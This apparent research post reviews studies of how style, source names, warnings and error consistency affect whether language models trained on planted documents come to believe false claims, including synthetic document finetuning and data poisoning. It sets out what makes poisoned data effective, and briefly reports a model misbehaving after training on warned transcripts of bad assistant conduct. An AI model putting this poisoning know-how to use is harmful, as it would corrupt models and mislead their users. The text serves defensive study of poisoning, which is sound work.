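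Formal style also helped models learn facts that nothing in their training text contradicted. Li and colleagues trained each model on a single style and tested it with multiple-choice questions. Models trained on newspaper-style or scientific text learned faster and ended up more accurate than those trained on the casual styles. Models also learned faster from text with correct spelling than from text with poor spelling.

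### Trust or readability

A model might learn more from a newspaper article than from a novel because it has learned that such articles are accurate, or because the article states its facts more plainly. A formal style would help an imitator in either case, but the model would be weighting its sources only in the first.

Some details of the results fit the second explanation better. Every template contained all five facts, so a model that discounted a badly spelled document as a whole should have discounted all five. But the preference for correct spelling was 74.5% for birth dates and 48.1% for fields of study. If each figure covers all 1,000 people, chance would typically shift it by only about 1.6 points, so the gap is too large to be noise. Birth dates had 67,200 possible values and each of the other facts had 100, so dates may have been harder to learn and more sensitive to anything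 distracting in the text.

Word order could also matter, since a model that learns a fact in one order has trouble recalling it in the other. If the novel templates delayed the name more often than the newspaper templates, the model would favor the novels' claims less often for that reason alone. The paper's sample sentences don't settle this, because the newspaper and novel examples both put the birth date first.

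Li and colleagues checked whether models preferred formal texts only because the test sentences were also plain and formal. They rewrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, with phrases such as "born under the bright sky of". The average preference for newspapers over novels hardly changed, at 64.8%, but the results for individual kinds of fact changed a great deal. The preference fell from 80.1% to 57.0% for birth dates and rose from 63.7% to 83.5% for fields of study. So the overall preference does not depend on matching styles, but its size for any one kind of fact depends heavily on the wording of the test sentences.

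The preference also varied between models. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model favoured newspapers over social media 77.3% of the time, compared with 60.7% for Llama 2 and between 57% and 60% for two Chinese models given translated versions. Yet Pythia was the least sensitive to spelling, with a score of 53.3%. This is some evidence that the two cues don't feed into one general judgement of credibility, because a model that responded strongly to one would then probably respond strongly to the other. Li and colleagues suggest that differences in pre-training data or methods may explain the variation.

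Within the Pythia family, the preference for newspapers grew with model size. Larger models may have learned more about which kinds of text are reliable, but they may also just be better at extracting facts from dense newspaper prose.

### Agreement with the majority of the data

Li and colleagues propose that a model learns which features of a text tend to go with agreement with other documents. Newspapers mostly agree with other documents about the world, while novels often don't. Under this hypothesis, the model uses the difference to determine which new documents to learn from.

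They tested whether they could create such a preference from nothing. The texts now began with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups, A and B. For some of the people, the training data also included neutral texts with no source, $m$ supporting A's version and $n$ supporting B's. The remaining people had only one text from each group, so the model could choose between the two versions only by how often the neutral texts about other people had supported each group.

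The preference score stayed close to 50% when support was equal and rose as support shifted towards A. At a ratio of 9 to 1, it kept rising until about the tenth pass through the data, so the model apparently needed a lot of repetition to learn which newspapers to follow. Berglund and colleagues had found something similar with two invented news outlets.

A second version replaced the names with a subtler cue. Every text cited *Global News*, but the volume numbers were below 1,000 in group A and above 1,000 in group B. The model still developed a preference, even though no single word separated the groups. Readability cannot explain either result, because the texts from both groups were equally plain.

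The position of the source also affected the model's internal activations. Activations for texts from the same group became similar when the newspaper's name came first, but the two groups were no longer distinct when it came last. This fits the prediction that a cue must come before a claim to change how the model learns it, although activations are only indirect evidence of which version the model would prefer.

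Li and colleagues then used the same method on the natural preference for newspapers over novels. The preference disappeared when neutral texts supported the two styles equally often, and reversed when they supported the novels nine times as often. The disappearance is probably the paper's best evidence that the preference has something to do with reliability. If the preference had existed only because facts were easier to extract from newspapers, it should have remained when both styles had equal support.

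This result is weaker evidence about where the preference came from, because a record of agreement can override a preference even if a similar record did not produce it during pre-training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources to test this by pre-training models on specially selected data. They also warn that results from artificial biographies may not carry over to real documents.

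If they are right, a developer could reduce the value of an encyclopedic tone by fine-tuning a model on data in which that tone predicts agreement no better than chance. But the model would then lose whatever protection the tone had given it against careless writing. The experiment measured the preference immediately after fine-tuning on a few templates, so nobody knows how long the change would last or whether it would extend to real newspaper articles.

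### Forty thousand documents with different names in them

Slocum and colleagues used much more realistic documents. They wanted to find out whether researchers can give a model a false belief that behaves like its real knowledge, which would be useful for some kinds of safety research. The most successful method was *synthetic document finetuning*, which further trains a model on many generated documents that all present a chosen claim as true.

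One of their claims was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They wrote a description of a world where this was true, and a language model turned it into thousands of news articles, textbook chapters, academic papers and other documents. In the standard experiment, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each for one claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

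Their tag experiments led Krasheninnikov and colleagues to ask whether it mattered how credible the documents looked. They had Claude, a language model from Anthropic, revise the finished documents in several ways, each time changing as little else as possible. In one version, all the people and institutions were real and well known. In another, they were invented but believable. A third version had no affiliations or other markers of credibility, and a fourth replaced technical language with everyday words.

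The first three versions were equally effective. The third is the plain baseline that the definition of amplification requires, so this is about as direct a measurement as anyone has made with natural cues. Amplification from the names of people and institutions was close to zero. The documents without names still had technical prose and the general form of an article or a textbook, so the result does not extend to those cues.

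Everyday language did lower belief on some measures. To see why this is hard to interpret, it helps to know how Slocum and colleagues measured belief:

- In the *open-ended* test, they asked an ordinary question about the subject, and another model judged whether the answer fitted the false claim or the truth. They discarded ambiguous answers.
- In the *multiple-choice* test, the model chose between one true and one false answer.
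- In *context comparison*, the model read full descriptions of both the true world and the false one, reasoned about them, and said which was correct.

The fall was clearest in context comparison, where the descriptions are highly technical. A model that had learned the claim in everyday words may have had more trouble recognizing it there. Slocum and colleagues also note that the rewrite often made the documents more generic as well as changing their tone, so they cannot tell exactly what reduced belief. A generic document might state the claim less precisely, which would make it less effective even if its style did not make it less credible to the model.

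### What mattered more than credibility

Other experiments in the same appendix found much larger effects. One began with deliberately poor documents that contradicted the invented story in places, referred to the claim only vaguely and contained obvious signs of machine generation, such as the placeholder "[Name Here]". Claude then corrected one kind of fault at a time. Making the documents consistent with the story or more direct about the claim raised belief substantially, while making them more realistic raised it much less. If models were very sensitive to how trustworthy a page looks, an unfilled placeholder would probably lower belief more.

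Slocum and colleagues also varied how many different prompts they used to generate the documents, while keeping the number of documents at 40,000. At the low end, every document paraphrased the same description. Variety made little difference when they asked about the claim directly, but the model trained on more varied documents was much better at applying the claim in less obvious settings. In the cake example, these included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out. A model trained only on paraphrases could give the false temperature without having internalized it to the same extent.

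Documents such as articles and textbook chapters worked better than plain explanatory passages about the claim, even with the same number of tokens. The documents also placed the claim in more varied settings, which helps for other reasons, so their familiar format may not explain the difference. Invented conversations between a user and an assistant worked as well as documents, as long as the model trained on both sides of the conversation. A conversation has no publisher and does not look like a reference work, though the sample conversation in the paper does cite a baking textbook and two culinary schools.

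The claim itself also made a large difference. Slocum and colleagues used 24 false claims, which they sorted into four groups:

| Kind of claim | Example | Relation to earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in January 2025 | Nothing contradicts it |
| Event before the data ends | A well-known golfer turned down a move to a rival tour in 2022 | Contradicts particular facts |
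| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts specialist knowledge |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

The probability that the original model assigned to the false answers in multiple-choice questions predicted how well each claim would take hold after fine-tuning. On most measures, it accounted for almost 60% of the variation between claims ($r^2$ of nearly 0.6). The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, were a weaker predictor.

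Implausible claims could still influence a model, but only in some situations. After training on the false law of gravity, the model used the law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the error when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticize a passage that stated the law. By contrast, the model usually maintained the more plausible claims even when another language model argued against them for four turns.

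These results agree with the prediction that a planted claim has the most influence where little contradicts it. They may also help explain why naming institutions had no apparent effect. A model can learn a claim that is already plausible given its earlier training from documents that state it clearly and consistently, even if they cite no authority.

### Why the two studies may disagree

One possible explanation is competition between conflicting claims. In the main experiment by Li and colleagues, each version of a fact was contradicted by another version that appeared in equally many documents in the same training data, so a cue could have determined which version the model favored. In the experiment by Slocum and colleagues, every generated document supported the false claim, and the true one came mainly from the model's earlier training. Nobody has tested whether adding true documents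 would make institutional names matter. Competition cannot be the full explanation, though, because Li and colleagues found faster learning from formal text even without a conflicting version, and the tags used by Krasheninnikov and colleagues had an effect on definitions that nothing contradicted.

With 40,000 documents, belief may also have been too high already for a cue to add much. When Slocum and colleagues varied the number of documents, belief usually began to appear between 2,000 and 10,000. At 10,000 it was already high for subtle falsehoods and events before the end of the training data, at least in the open-ended and multiple-choice tests. If a famous name made each document count for 20% more, 40,000 documents would have the effect of 48,000, and an experimenter would see no change if belief had nearly stopped rising by that point. The same 20% might be visible with 4,000 documents.

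That explanation works only for a small effect. Belief in the context comparison test was still rising between 10,000 and 40,000 documents, and everyday language lowered it, so this measure had not reached its limit. The cue in the invented collection multiplied a document's weight by 7.3. If names had been worth as much, removing them would have been like cutting the 40,000 documents to about 5,500, in the middle of the range where belief was only emerging. Slocum and colleagues would surely have noticed a drop that large. This calculation relies on the untested assumption that extra weight and extra documents have the same effect, but it suggests that names have at most a modest influence in this setting.

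Li and colleagues changed the style of the whole text, while the other study's three versions with different names kept the same technical prose. In its everyday-language version, which is closer to what Li and colleagues did, the less formal text also had less influence. The studies therefore disagree mostly about names, and Li and colleagues did not test famous ones. Their invented newspapers gained influence only after the model had seen how often each group agreed with other texts.

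Naming a famous institution in a document may have so little effect on what a model learns because anyone can name one. Careful articles cite NASA, but so do conspiracy theories, and a model that has read both may have learned that the name is weak evidence of a page's accuracy. This is conjecture, since nobody has measured how well such mentions predict accuracy in web data. Many of the names may also have come after the claim they were meant to support, too late to affect how the model learned it.

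Believable invented institutions may have worked as well as real ones because they belong to the same category. Jia and Wu saw something similar with their misplaced tags. A model trained on the word "Reward" responded most to related words, less to "Florp" and "Temperature", and least to "Cost", though the order differed in other models. But this similarity cannot explain why removing all the names also had no effect.

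Studies of text that a system reads while answering provide some further evidence on style and names. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), AI systems that search for material and write reports adopted a false conclusion 61.0% of the time when the misleading text looked like a research paper, and 37.5% when it looked like a social media post. Changing the source's authority from high to low made a smaller difference, reducing the rate from 61.0% to 46.2%. Formality does not fully explain the effect of style, because blogs misled the systems more often than news articles did (53.0% against 44.0%). Names also mattered in that study, and *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models which process both images and text have built-in expectations about the credibility of particular news outlets. However, the outlet that publishes a page is a different cue from an institution the page mentions,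 and neither study tested what a model learns from a document in training.

The different measures may also explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues' preference score can detect a very slight tilt in probabilities, while Slocum and colleagues looked at the answers and choices a model produced. A tilt that decides 61% of close contests could be too small to change many answers. Model size, however, makes the disagreement harder to explain. Li and colleagues found stronger preferences in larger models, and Slocum and colleagues used a model ten times as large as theirs. That trend does not seem to hold, at least for names.

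An obvious next experiment would repeat the four rewrites with 500 or 2,000 documents per claim, both with and without genuine documents that contradict the claim. *Layer of Truth* provides a design for including the genuine documents. It pairs true and false versions of the same statements and mixes them in fixed proportions, with the false ones making up, for example, 10%, 50%, 90% or all of the new training text. An experimenter could keep the proportion fixed and change only whether the true or the false versions carry the reliability cue.

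Nobody seems to have published such a test by late 2026. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), ordinary synthetic document finetuning still used 10,000 documents per claim. The study also trained a model on only about 200 to 500 documents per claim, but it supplied the claim in the prompt too, so that result is little evidence about learning from documents alone. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) took its training documents from misinformation on Facebook and found that the false relationship they asserted affected the model's responses on that topic, so a claim can evidently influence a model even when its source is casual.

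## Documents marked as false or unreliable

In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found that a planted claim loses little of its influence on a model when a notice at the top of the page calls the content false. If models discount text from bad sources, the notice should remove most of that influence. This discount is the part of source-weighting that protects models, but it would also let an imitator gain influence just by leaving out signs of unreliability.

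### Warnings before and after the text

The group used six fabricated claims, including that the pop star Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre gold medal at the 2024 Olympics, that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on the programming language Python, that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015, and that an invented man called Brennan Holloway works as a dentist. For each claim, they generated varied documents that presented it as true. The documents include Reddit-style threads about whether Sheeran should have spent £4 million on a training facility. Penman (2026), who reused some of these documents in *Epistemic Goggles*, puts their number at about 10,000 per claim.

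Mayne and colleagues then put several sentences of warning before and after every document. The warnings stated, in varying words, that the events were entirely made up and that readers should not believe them. In a stronger version, they also put reminders directly before and after each sentence that mentioned the claim. They trained Qwen3.5-397B, a large openly available model, on one claim at a time and asked it 50 questions about each, including some to check whether it was only repeating the documents.

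The average belief rate rose from 2.5% before training to 92.4% after training on documents without warnings, and to 88.6% after training on documents with them. Belief was similarly high with the repeated reminders. Belief also rose despite warnings in a smaller Qwen model, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

Milder qualifiers were no better at preventing belief. With the smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B, the group replaced the denials with four other kinds of qualifier, including labelling the claim as fiction and giving it a 3% probability of being true. The belief rate rose from 12.0% to above 97% in every case, whether the qualifiers appeared only at the start and end of a document or around every relevant sentence.

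Models can disregard warnings about behaviour as well as about facts. In one experiment, Qwen3-30B was trained on transcripts of an assistant behaving badly, each opening with a warning that the model should not respond this way. It misbehaved about as often as it did after training on the same transcripts without the warning. Some other models did not show this pattern.

Penman found much the same result in Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model. He used two of the original claims and two new sets of invented subjects, and counted how often the model's answers treated the claim as false.

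| Subject of the documents | Claim rejected, no warnings in training | Claim rejected, warnings in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran's gold medal | 22% | 22% |
| Brennan Holloway, dentist | 30% | 0% |
| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% |
| 50 other invented subjects | 7% | 12% |

A useful warning would make the right-hand column much higher than the left. In the dentist row it is actually lower, though that row's 30% is uncertain by about 20 points either way.

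Like the test of famous names, these experiments might have missed a discount because belief was already so high. But Penman also tracked the model's answers every five training steps, and if the model had discounted the marked documents, it should have come to believe their claims more slowly. The warnings did little to slow it.

### The same warnings in a prompt

When Mayne and colleagues put the documents and their warnings in the prompt instead of the training data, the belief rate was only 15.3%. So the model can follow the warnings when they are in its prompt, but it doesn't apply them to what it learns in training.

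Part of the reason is probably that a prompt keeps the warning and the claim together, so the model can take both into account when it answers. After training, the model gets a question such as "Who won the 100 metres in 2024?" without the warning, which affects the answer only if the model stored it in a form that can do so.

Rewording the denial made much more difference than repeating it. When the annotations also gave the true version of events, such as that Noah Lyles won the race, the average belief rate was 39.9%, and the most plausible claims still had the highest rates. The group also wrote new documents that called the claim a myth and denied it within the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". For the two claims tested this way, the belief rates were 0% and 7%.

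The 7% rate was for the claim that Holloway is a dentist. The model's open-ended answers denied this, but it still filled gaps in sentences with "dentist". Thousands of statements that he is not a dentist had linked his name to the word, and the model had learned nothing else about him. When the group excluded words related to dentistry from the training error, so that the model was no longer trained to predict them, the rate fell to 1.6%.

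Next-word prediction offers a fairly simple explanation for why "did not win" worked. To predict that sentence, a model has to make "did not" more probable after Sheeran's name. A warning two paragraphs earlier leaves the sentence "Sheeran won" intact, so the model is still trained to predict those words. The myth documents were also coherent texts about a falsehood, while the warned ones told a false story at length and contradicted it only in the surrounding warnings. Either the position of the denial or the coherence of the text could have helped.

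An informal test suggests that specific denials work better than general ones. In *gabeorosan's shortform*, forum user gabeorosan reported that models mostly ignored a flat statement that a document was false, but believed its claim less if a credible expert denied it or if the document was attributed to a known fiction writer. Another reader pointed out that a test on a single claim could not show that models respond to who is speaking, and gabeorosan agreed that the result was largely due to phrasing. Any mention of athletics or medals in the denial seemed to make a significant difference, so the models may have learned only to disbelieve that one fact.

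### Two ways to fit the same documents

A model can learn to predict the documents that carry warnings in at least two ways. It can learn that Sheeran won the race, or that texts with this sort of warning go on to describe a victory that never happened. Mayne and colleagues argue that training has an *inductive bias* towards the first solution, meaning that it tends to reach that solution even though the second fits the data equally well.

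To show that a model can learn to predict warned documents without believing their claim, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B on warned documents about the Vesuvius eruption together with 150 questions about the claim. The model had generated the answers to these questions before training, and none of them endorsed the eruption. The trained model denied the claim, and its average error per token on unseen warned documents fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same value as without the questions. When the researchers removed the questions and continued training on the documents alone, the belief rate rose quickly.

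A model can therefore represent the claim as false and still predict the documents, but it does not stay in that state under ordinary training. This mostly describes the preference rather than explaining it, and Mayne and colleagues leave its origin to future work. Penman suggests that the warning may contain too few tokens relative to the rest of the document. The repeated reminders are evidence against the simplest version of that idea, because they added a lot of warning text but had very little effect.

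Bayesian inference from the number of denials does not explain the results. People rarely bother to deny something that nobody believes, so a model could reasonably treat thousands of denials as some evidence that the claim has a basis. But documents that say Sheeran "did not win" deny the claim just as persistently, and they produced almost no belief.

### Does pre-training behave the same way?

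Some people who have discussed the study think that the effect is limited to fine-tuning. Language models know that Harry Potter is fiction, even though the novels don't include a warning with each mention of Hogwarts. If neglect were as strong in pre-training as in these experiments, models would presumably mistake fiction for fact much more often.

Several features of the experiments give reason to take that seriously. They used thousands of documents about one claim, whereas a pre-training batch mixes the claim with unrelated text and perhaps with accurate reports of the same race. Learning to predict both the false story and the accurate reports would push a model to separate them. The experiments also used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Results were stable across different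 sizes of this added set, up to the largest the software supported, but the group did not train all of a model's weights. Lower learning rates, closer to those of pre-training, might matter too.

However, the Harry Potter example is weaker than it looks, because many other pages state directly that the books are novels, which is the kind of denial that worked. One of the researchers also recalls an unpublished run in which half the documents asserted a claim and the other half denied it within the sentence. Final belief in the more outlandish claims was close to zero. A model may learn what is fictional mostly from such competing documents, and very little from labels on the fiction itself.

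Models can also treat a claim as fiction when nothing labels it as false. In another unpublished run, the researchers trained Kimi K2.5 on documents about an invented earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023. The model often mentioned the earthquake while reasoning and then dismissed it as the plot of *San Andreas*, a 2015 disaster film. Adding denials to the documents never seemed to make this much more common. The researcher who reported the result suspects that the learning rate was too low, so it is only anecdotal. Still, it fits the idea that a claim's relation to what the model learned earlier matters more than a notice that the claim is false.

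Retracted scientific papers would be a good natural test, because journals usually leave the text online with a notice at the top. In rough early checks, the group found models that repeated a retracted paper's findings when asked a related question, but said it had been retracted when asked about the paper itself. This looks like the same neglect. But the training data may have included copies from before the retraction and articles about it, so the checks cannot isolate the effect of the notice.

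### Disclaimers and pretending

Mayne and colleagues built on an observation by Slocum and colleagues, who in 2025 added disclaimers to documents they had generated. The shortest disclaimer stated that the document was synthetic and that someone had inserted it into training data to make a model believe something false. A longer one also identified the false parts, and a third called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". All of them lowered belief in egregious claims, such as the inverse cube law of gravity, but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible falsehoods. Moving the notice into invented conversations made no difference.

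When asked, the model easily identified the disclaimed documents as false. Even without a disclaimer, Llama 3.3 70B rated the documents on many of the claims as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as the labelled ones, and it still learned from them. Slocum and colleagues also trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining synthetic document finetuning, then used the technique on it. The technique worked as well as it had without that training.

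The two studies disagree somewhat about egregious claims. The claim that Sheeran won a gold medal is extremely implausible, yet warnings barely lowered the average belief rate in the later study. Mayne and colleagues had changed how they generated documents to make models more likely to believe the claims, which may have made warnings less effective. They also used a different and much larger model.

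One intervention in the earlier study did stop the model from believing the false claims. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began with a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer puts before a user's first message. The prompt described the false facts, labeled them as false and instructed the model to pretend they were true. When the researchers tested the model without the prompt, it did not believe even the plausible claims. They think the training changed how the model plays a role but not what it says in its normal character.

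A less psychological explanation may be that the system prompt contained a full description of the false facts, so the model could predict the rest of the conversation by copying from it, with little need to store the facts in its weights. Mayne and colleagues mention a short, unpublished experiment that gives some support to this explanation. They put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message, did not train the model to predict that paragraph, and used an entire document as the assistant's reply. This prevented all belief in the claim, apparently without any instruction to pretend.

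The result for ordinary documents fits both explanations. When Slocum and colleagues put the description and the instruction to pretend at the top of a document instead of in a system prompt, belief in egregious claims disappeared, but some belief in the others remained. The model may take on a role less readily outside a conversation, or it may also have been learning to predict the description itself, and so practised the false facts there. Developers cannot easily use this method on web pages, because they would need to know what each page falsely claims.

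### Stated and demonstrated unreliability

These results are hard to reconcile with the tag experiments, in which a distrusted tag did reduce learning. It is unclear why a random string, "qwerty", would reduce learning when several sentences of plain English did not.

A plausible hypothesis is that a model learns to discount text with a particular label if relying on such text has worsened its predictions in training, but not merely because the label marks the text as false. Krasheninnikov and colleagues attached the distrusted tag to about a thousand false definitions, and a model that relied on them predicted the training answers badly. But treating Sheeran as the winner did not worsen the model's predictions on any training document, so nothing pushed it to learn less from text that followed a warning.

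The experiments with invented news outlets fit this idea, since each outlet's influence on the model depended on its record, even though nobody told the model which outlets were better.

If the hypothesis is right, it also counts against the idea that the tags worked simply by coming to mean "is" and "is not". The warnings used words the model already understood to state that a claim was false, yet they hardly affected what it learned, so a label's meaning alone does not seem to be enough.

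Nobody has compared the two kinds of label directly, though, and the experiments differ in other ways. Each alias had only one definition, while each claim about Sheeran or Vesuvius appeared in thousands of documents. The tags also had only a small effect on most questions. Both kinds of label may slightly weaken a document's influence on the model, and repeating a claim thousands of times may outweigh that effect.

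Some evidence also counts against the hypothesis. Mayne and colleagues suspect that models have not learned how to update on documents with such annotations because these are rare in training data. They tried to address this on a small scale by combining documents that carried warnings, covering a number of claims, with documents that consistently described the same claims as false. The results were mixed or negative. A thousand examples might succeed where a small set did not, but the most direct attempt so far to show models that the warnings are reliable has not made the warnings effective. The group concludes that if models do learn to discount misinformation by its source, the mechanism is weaker than one might expect or does not generalize broadly.

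A better test would vary the type of label and its history independently. Experimenters could use either a random tag or a written warning, each with either no history or a record of a thousand contradicted claims. They would then train the model on new claims under each of the four combinations and compare belief rates. If the effect depends on history, the tag and the warning should produce similar belief rates when their histories match.

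### What an imitator gains by leaving the signs out

In the main experiment with Qwen3.5-397B, removing the warnings would have gained a planted claim 3.8 points. Nobody would label their own planted claim as false, but the figure gives some idea of how much subtler signs of unreliability matter. If a model scarcely discounts text that is explicitly labelled as fabricated, a careless layout or a gossipy tone is unlikely to reduce a claim's influence much, unless pages like that have often been wrong in the training data. Removing such signs to imitate a reliable source would then gain little, and the model would have little protection against falsehoods that aren't disguised at all.

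This matters for developers who would rather label falsehoods than remove them. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes to "immunize" models by making 5% to 10% of the fine-tuning tokens fact-checked false claims, each marked as false and paired with a correction. The corrections are the more promising part, because they reduced belief to 39.9% when warnings alone had almost no effect, but that is still high for claims the model rejected before training. Spreading the falsehoods among truthful data, as proposed, should be less dangerous than repeating each one in thousands of documents. Still, writing "Sheeran did not win" would be safer than reproducing the false story under a warning. The same may be true for fact-checking sites, whose pages can end up in training data whether or not the writers intend it.

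Penman proposes changing the training process rather than the text. His method, Goggles, uses small networks to modify the gradients while a model trains on selected documents. He first trains these networks to imitate how the model would answer if a prompt had told it that the content was fictional. He can then apply them to documents they have never seen. On the four sets of subjects in the table, models trained this way rejected the claims 76% to 94% of the time, although the documents carried no warnings. Their scores on two general tests did not measurably drop.

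So far he has tried the method only with LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it stops working if the learning rate is lower than the one used to prepare it. The method also cannot find false documents. A developer has to choose which documents to pass through it, and nobody would choose a well-disguised planted page.

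## How many false documents, and how consistent

Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn about "consistent-seeming support" from conspiracy theories, a risk that does not depend on a copied layout or web address. If a model learns more from documents that agree with one another, then agreement is itself a reliability cue, and someone can supply it by planting several documents that agree.

For example, the invented news outlets that gained influence over GPT-3 did so only because they agreed with unattributed texts. If an imitator had written those texts, the training data would have been identical, so the outlets would have had the same influence.

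### Scattered mistakes and a shared rule

A *coherent error* is a falsehood that follows one consistent rule across documents, while random errors share no such rule. A hundred people who each misremember a date will give many different wrong dates, but a hundred pages by one imitator can all give the same one. *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests whether this difference affects what a model learns. Krestnikov has heavily revised the paper, a single-author preprint, since posting it in March 2026.

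Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on step-by-step solutions to mathematical problems, half of them right and half wrong. A program made the random errors by inserting a plausible slip, such as a wrong sign, at a random step. The coherent errors broke the same rule in every wrong solution to a given type of problem, for example by treating a × b as a × (b − 1), so that 6 × 7 came out as 36. The models were trained on nothing else, so any preference for the right solutions had to come from the solutions themselves.

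The first version of the paper measured how often a model gave the right solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. It did so in 83.1% of comparisons with random errors and about half of comparisons with coherent ones. But this measure exaggerates the preference for truth when there are many different errors. If the right answer to a problem appears in half of the training examples and five wrong answers appear in a tenth each, a model that reproduces these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong one 10%. The right answer then comes out ahead in every comparison, although the model favors it only because it appears more often than any single wrong answer.

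The revised version instead compares the right answer with every wrong answer that the error program could have produced:

$$\text{share} = \frac{p(\text{right})}{p(\text{right}) + \sum_j p(\text{wrong}_j)}$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model assigns to an answer. In the example, the share is 50%, so a score above 50% means the model favours the right answer more than its frequency warrants.

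When the errors were random, the right answer had a share of 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters, though pairwise comparison had suggested 77.6%. When the errors were coherent, its share was between 43.5% and 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to differences in answer length, and the lowest figure rose to 49.3% when the model processed text in units larger than single characters. So training produced a preference for the truth, and a modest one, only when the errors were random.

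That modest preference persisted when random errors outnumbered right answers. With four wrong solutions for every right one, a model that matched frequencies would give the right answer a share of 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it about 36%. A coherent false rule had no such handicap. When it appeared in 60% of the solutions, it beat the right answer in 72% of pairwise comparisons, and at 80% it won 90% of them. (Pairwise comparison is fair in this case because each problem has only one wrong answer.)

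Agreement among false documents helps an imitator mostly because the same false answer appears more often. In a second collection of problems, each had about 5.5 possible wrong answers on average. When the errors were random, the wrong answers together received about 41% of the probability, or roughly 7% each. When the errors were coherent, all the false solutions supported a single wrong answer, which received about 50%. Frequency explains all but about 9 points of the increase from 7% to 50%.

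The result for coherent falsehoods also held for ordinary text. Krestnikov changed the names in Wikipedia paragraphs according to one fixed scheme, and models of up to 86 million parameters preferred the original paragraph in only 45.9% to 48.7% of comparisons. The one exception among the mathematical experiments was a differently constructed false rule, which lost some probability to the truth. It is therefore still unclear which properties of a rule decide the outcome.

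### Errors that a model can predict

Krestnikov first explained these results by compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, and one rule takes less space than a long list of unrelated exceptions. On this account, the true rule should have an advantage over random errors but not over an equally simple false rule. A model should favour the truth more strongly as the false system becomes more complicated.

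The revised paper withdraws that last claim. Two experiments had seemed to support it because pairwise scores rose as the false system became more complicated, but the share did not rise. The paper also withdraws the claims that coherent errors push the right answer below chance and that models of every size prefer the truth over random errors. In the main collection of problems, that preference appeared only at 86 million parameters. In the second collection, it appeared at 12 million and above.

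A later test points to a different factor, whether a model can predict which wrong answer comes next. Krestnikov gave each problem a fixed set of possible wrong answers. In one training dataset, the program chose among them at random. In another, the last digit of a number in the problem determined the choice, so a model could learn the pattern. The scoring used the same set of wrong answers in both cases. The table shows the right answer's share in models with 474 million parameters.

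| How the program chose the wrong answer | Share of the right answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By a fixed rule that the models never learned | 54.8% |
| By three digits | 48.8% |
| By two digits | 49.2% |
| By one digit | 43.4% |

With an easily learned pattern, the share fell from about 5 points above chance to about 7 below it. The second row shows that a rule did not matter unless the model could learn it. Models with about 3 billion parameters gave similar results, with shares of 56.6% for random choice and 43.7% for the one-digit pattern.

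The models still favored the right answer over the wrong answer that the pattern selected, giving it 65.1% of the probability when only those two were compared. Its share of the whole family was below 50% because the models also gave some probability to other wrong answers. That low share may simply reflect lower confidence in the right answer. The two sets of training data also contained different problems, which could have affected the result. The test is good evidence that predictability matters, but not that models can favor a patterned falsehood over an equally common truth.

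A planted claim that repeats the same statement is as predictable as an error can be, so a model is unlikely to discount it as it would scattered mistakes. But other documents may contradict the claim's consequences. When Krestnikov added verification steps to problems with coherent errors, the smallest model preferred the correct solution in 70.9% of pairwise comparisons. The revised paper has not confirmed this with the better measure. If the result holds, it would support the idea that a false rule has less influence when the training text also shows where the rule fails.

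### False facts against existing knowledge

A deployed model that trains on planted text has usually learned the truth already. *Layer of Truth* tested this situation by taking Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters that had finished their original training and training them further on texts about 52 facts, such as that the rubber object hockey players hit is a puck. Each fact had one plausible false alternative, in this case "ball", so the false texts always agreed with one another.

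The *poisoning ratio* is the share of these texts that gave the false version. All the texts were about the chosen facts, so the ratio is not a share of an ordinary training set.

| Poisoning ratio | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

The paper's abstract gives over 55% for ratios of 50% or more, but the detailed results support that figure only for ratios of 90% and 100%.

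Typically, 25% to 35% of answers clearly matched neither version, and this proportion changed little as the ratio rose. So with equal numbers of true and false texts, the right answer was probably somewhat more common than the false one. The models' earlier knowledge may have given the truth an advantage it lacked in Krestnikov's coherent experiments, where the models started with no knowledge.

In some results, earlier knowledge seemed to provide less protection. Preferences moved further towards the falsehood for concrete and very common facts than for specialized or time-specific ones. This seems to conflict with the prediction that planted claims do worst where reliable coverage is plentiful. But the further training used only the texts in the experiment, so the model no longer saw honest documents from its original training alongside the false ones. Reliable coverage may protect a fact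 mainly when the model is trained on it together with the planted text.

A model's preference often stayed stable for a long time and then switched within a few checkpoints. When all the texts were false, the first visible shift came after about 1,000 training steps. *Layer of Truth* puts this at about 100,000 tokens, although its stated settings allow for up to a million.

A language model processes text through a sequence of layers. To find where the change occurred, the researchers estimated which answer the models would give if processing stopped at each layer. At ratios of 50% or more, the shift towards the false answer appeared mostly in the last dozen of the 36 layers of the 3-billion-parameter model. The researchers then copied internal activations from a clean model into a poisoned one while it answered. This restored the preference for the right answer in up to 56.8% of cases, with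 the largest effects in the late layers, but it worked less well when the false preference was strong. Because the activations came from a clean model, this result helps locate the change but does not show that the poisoned model still stored the truth.

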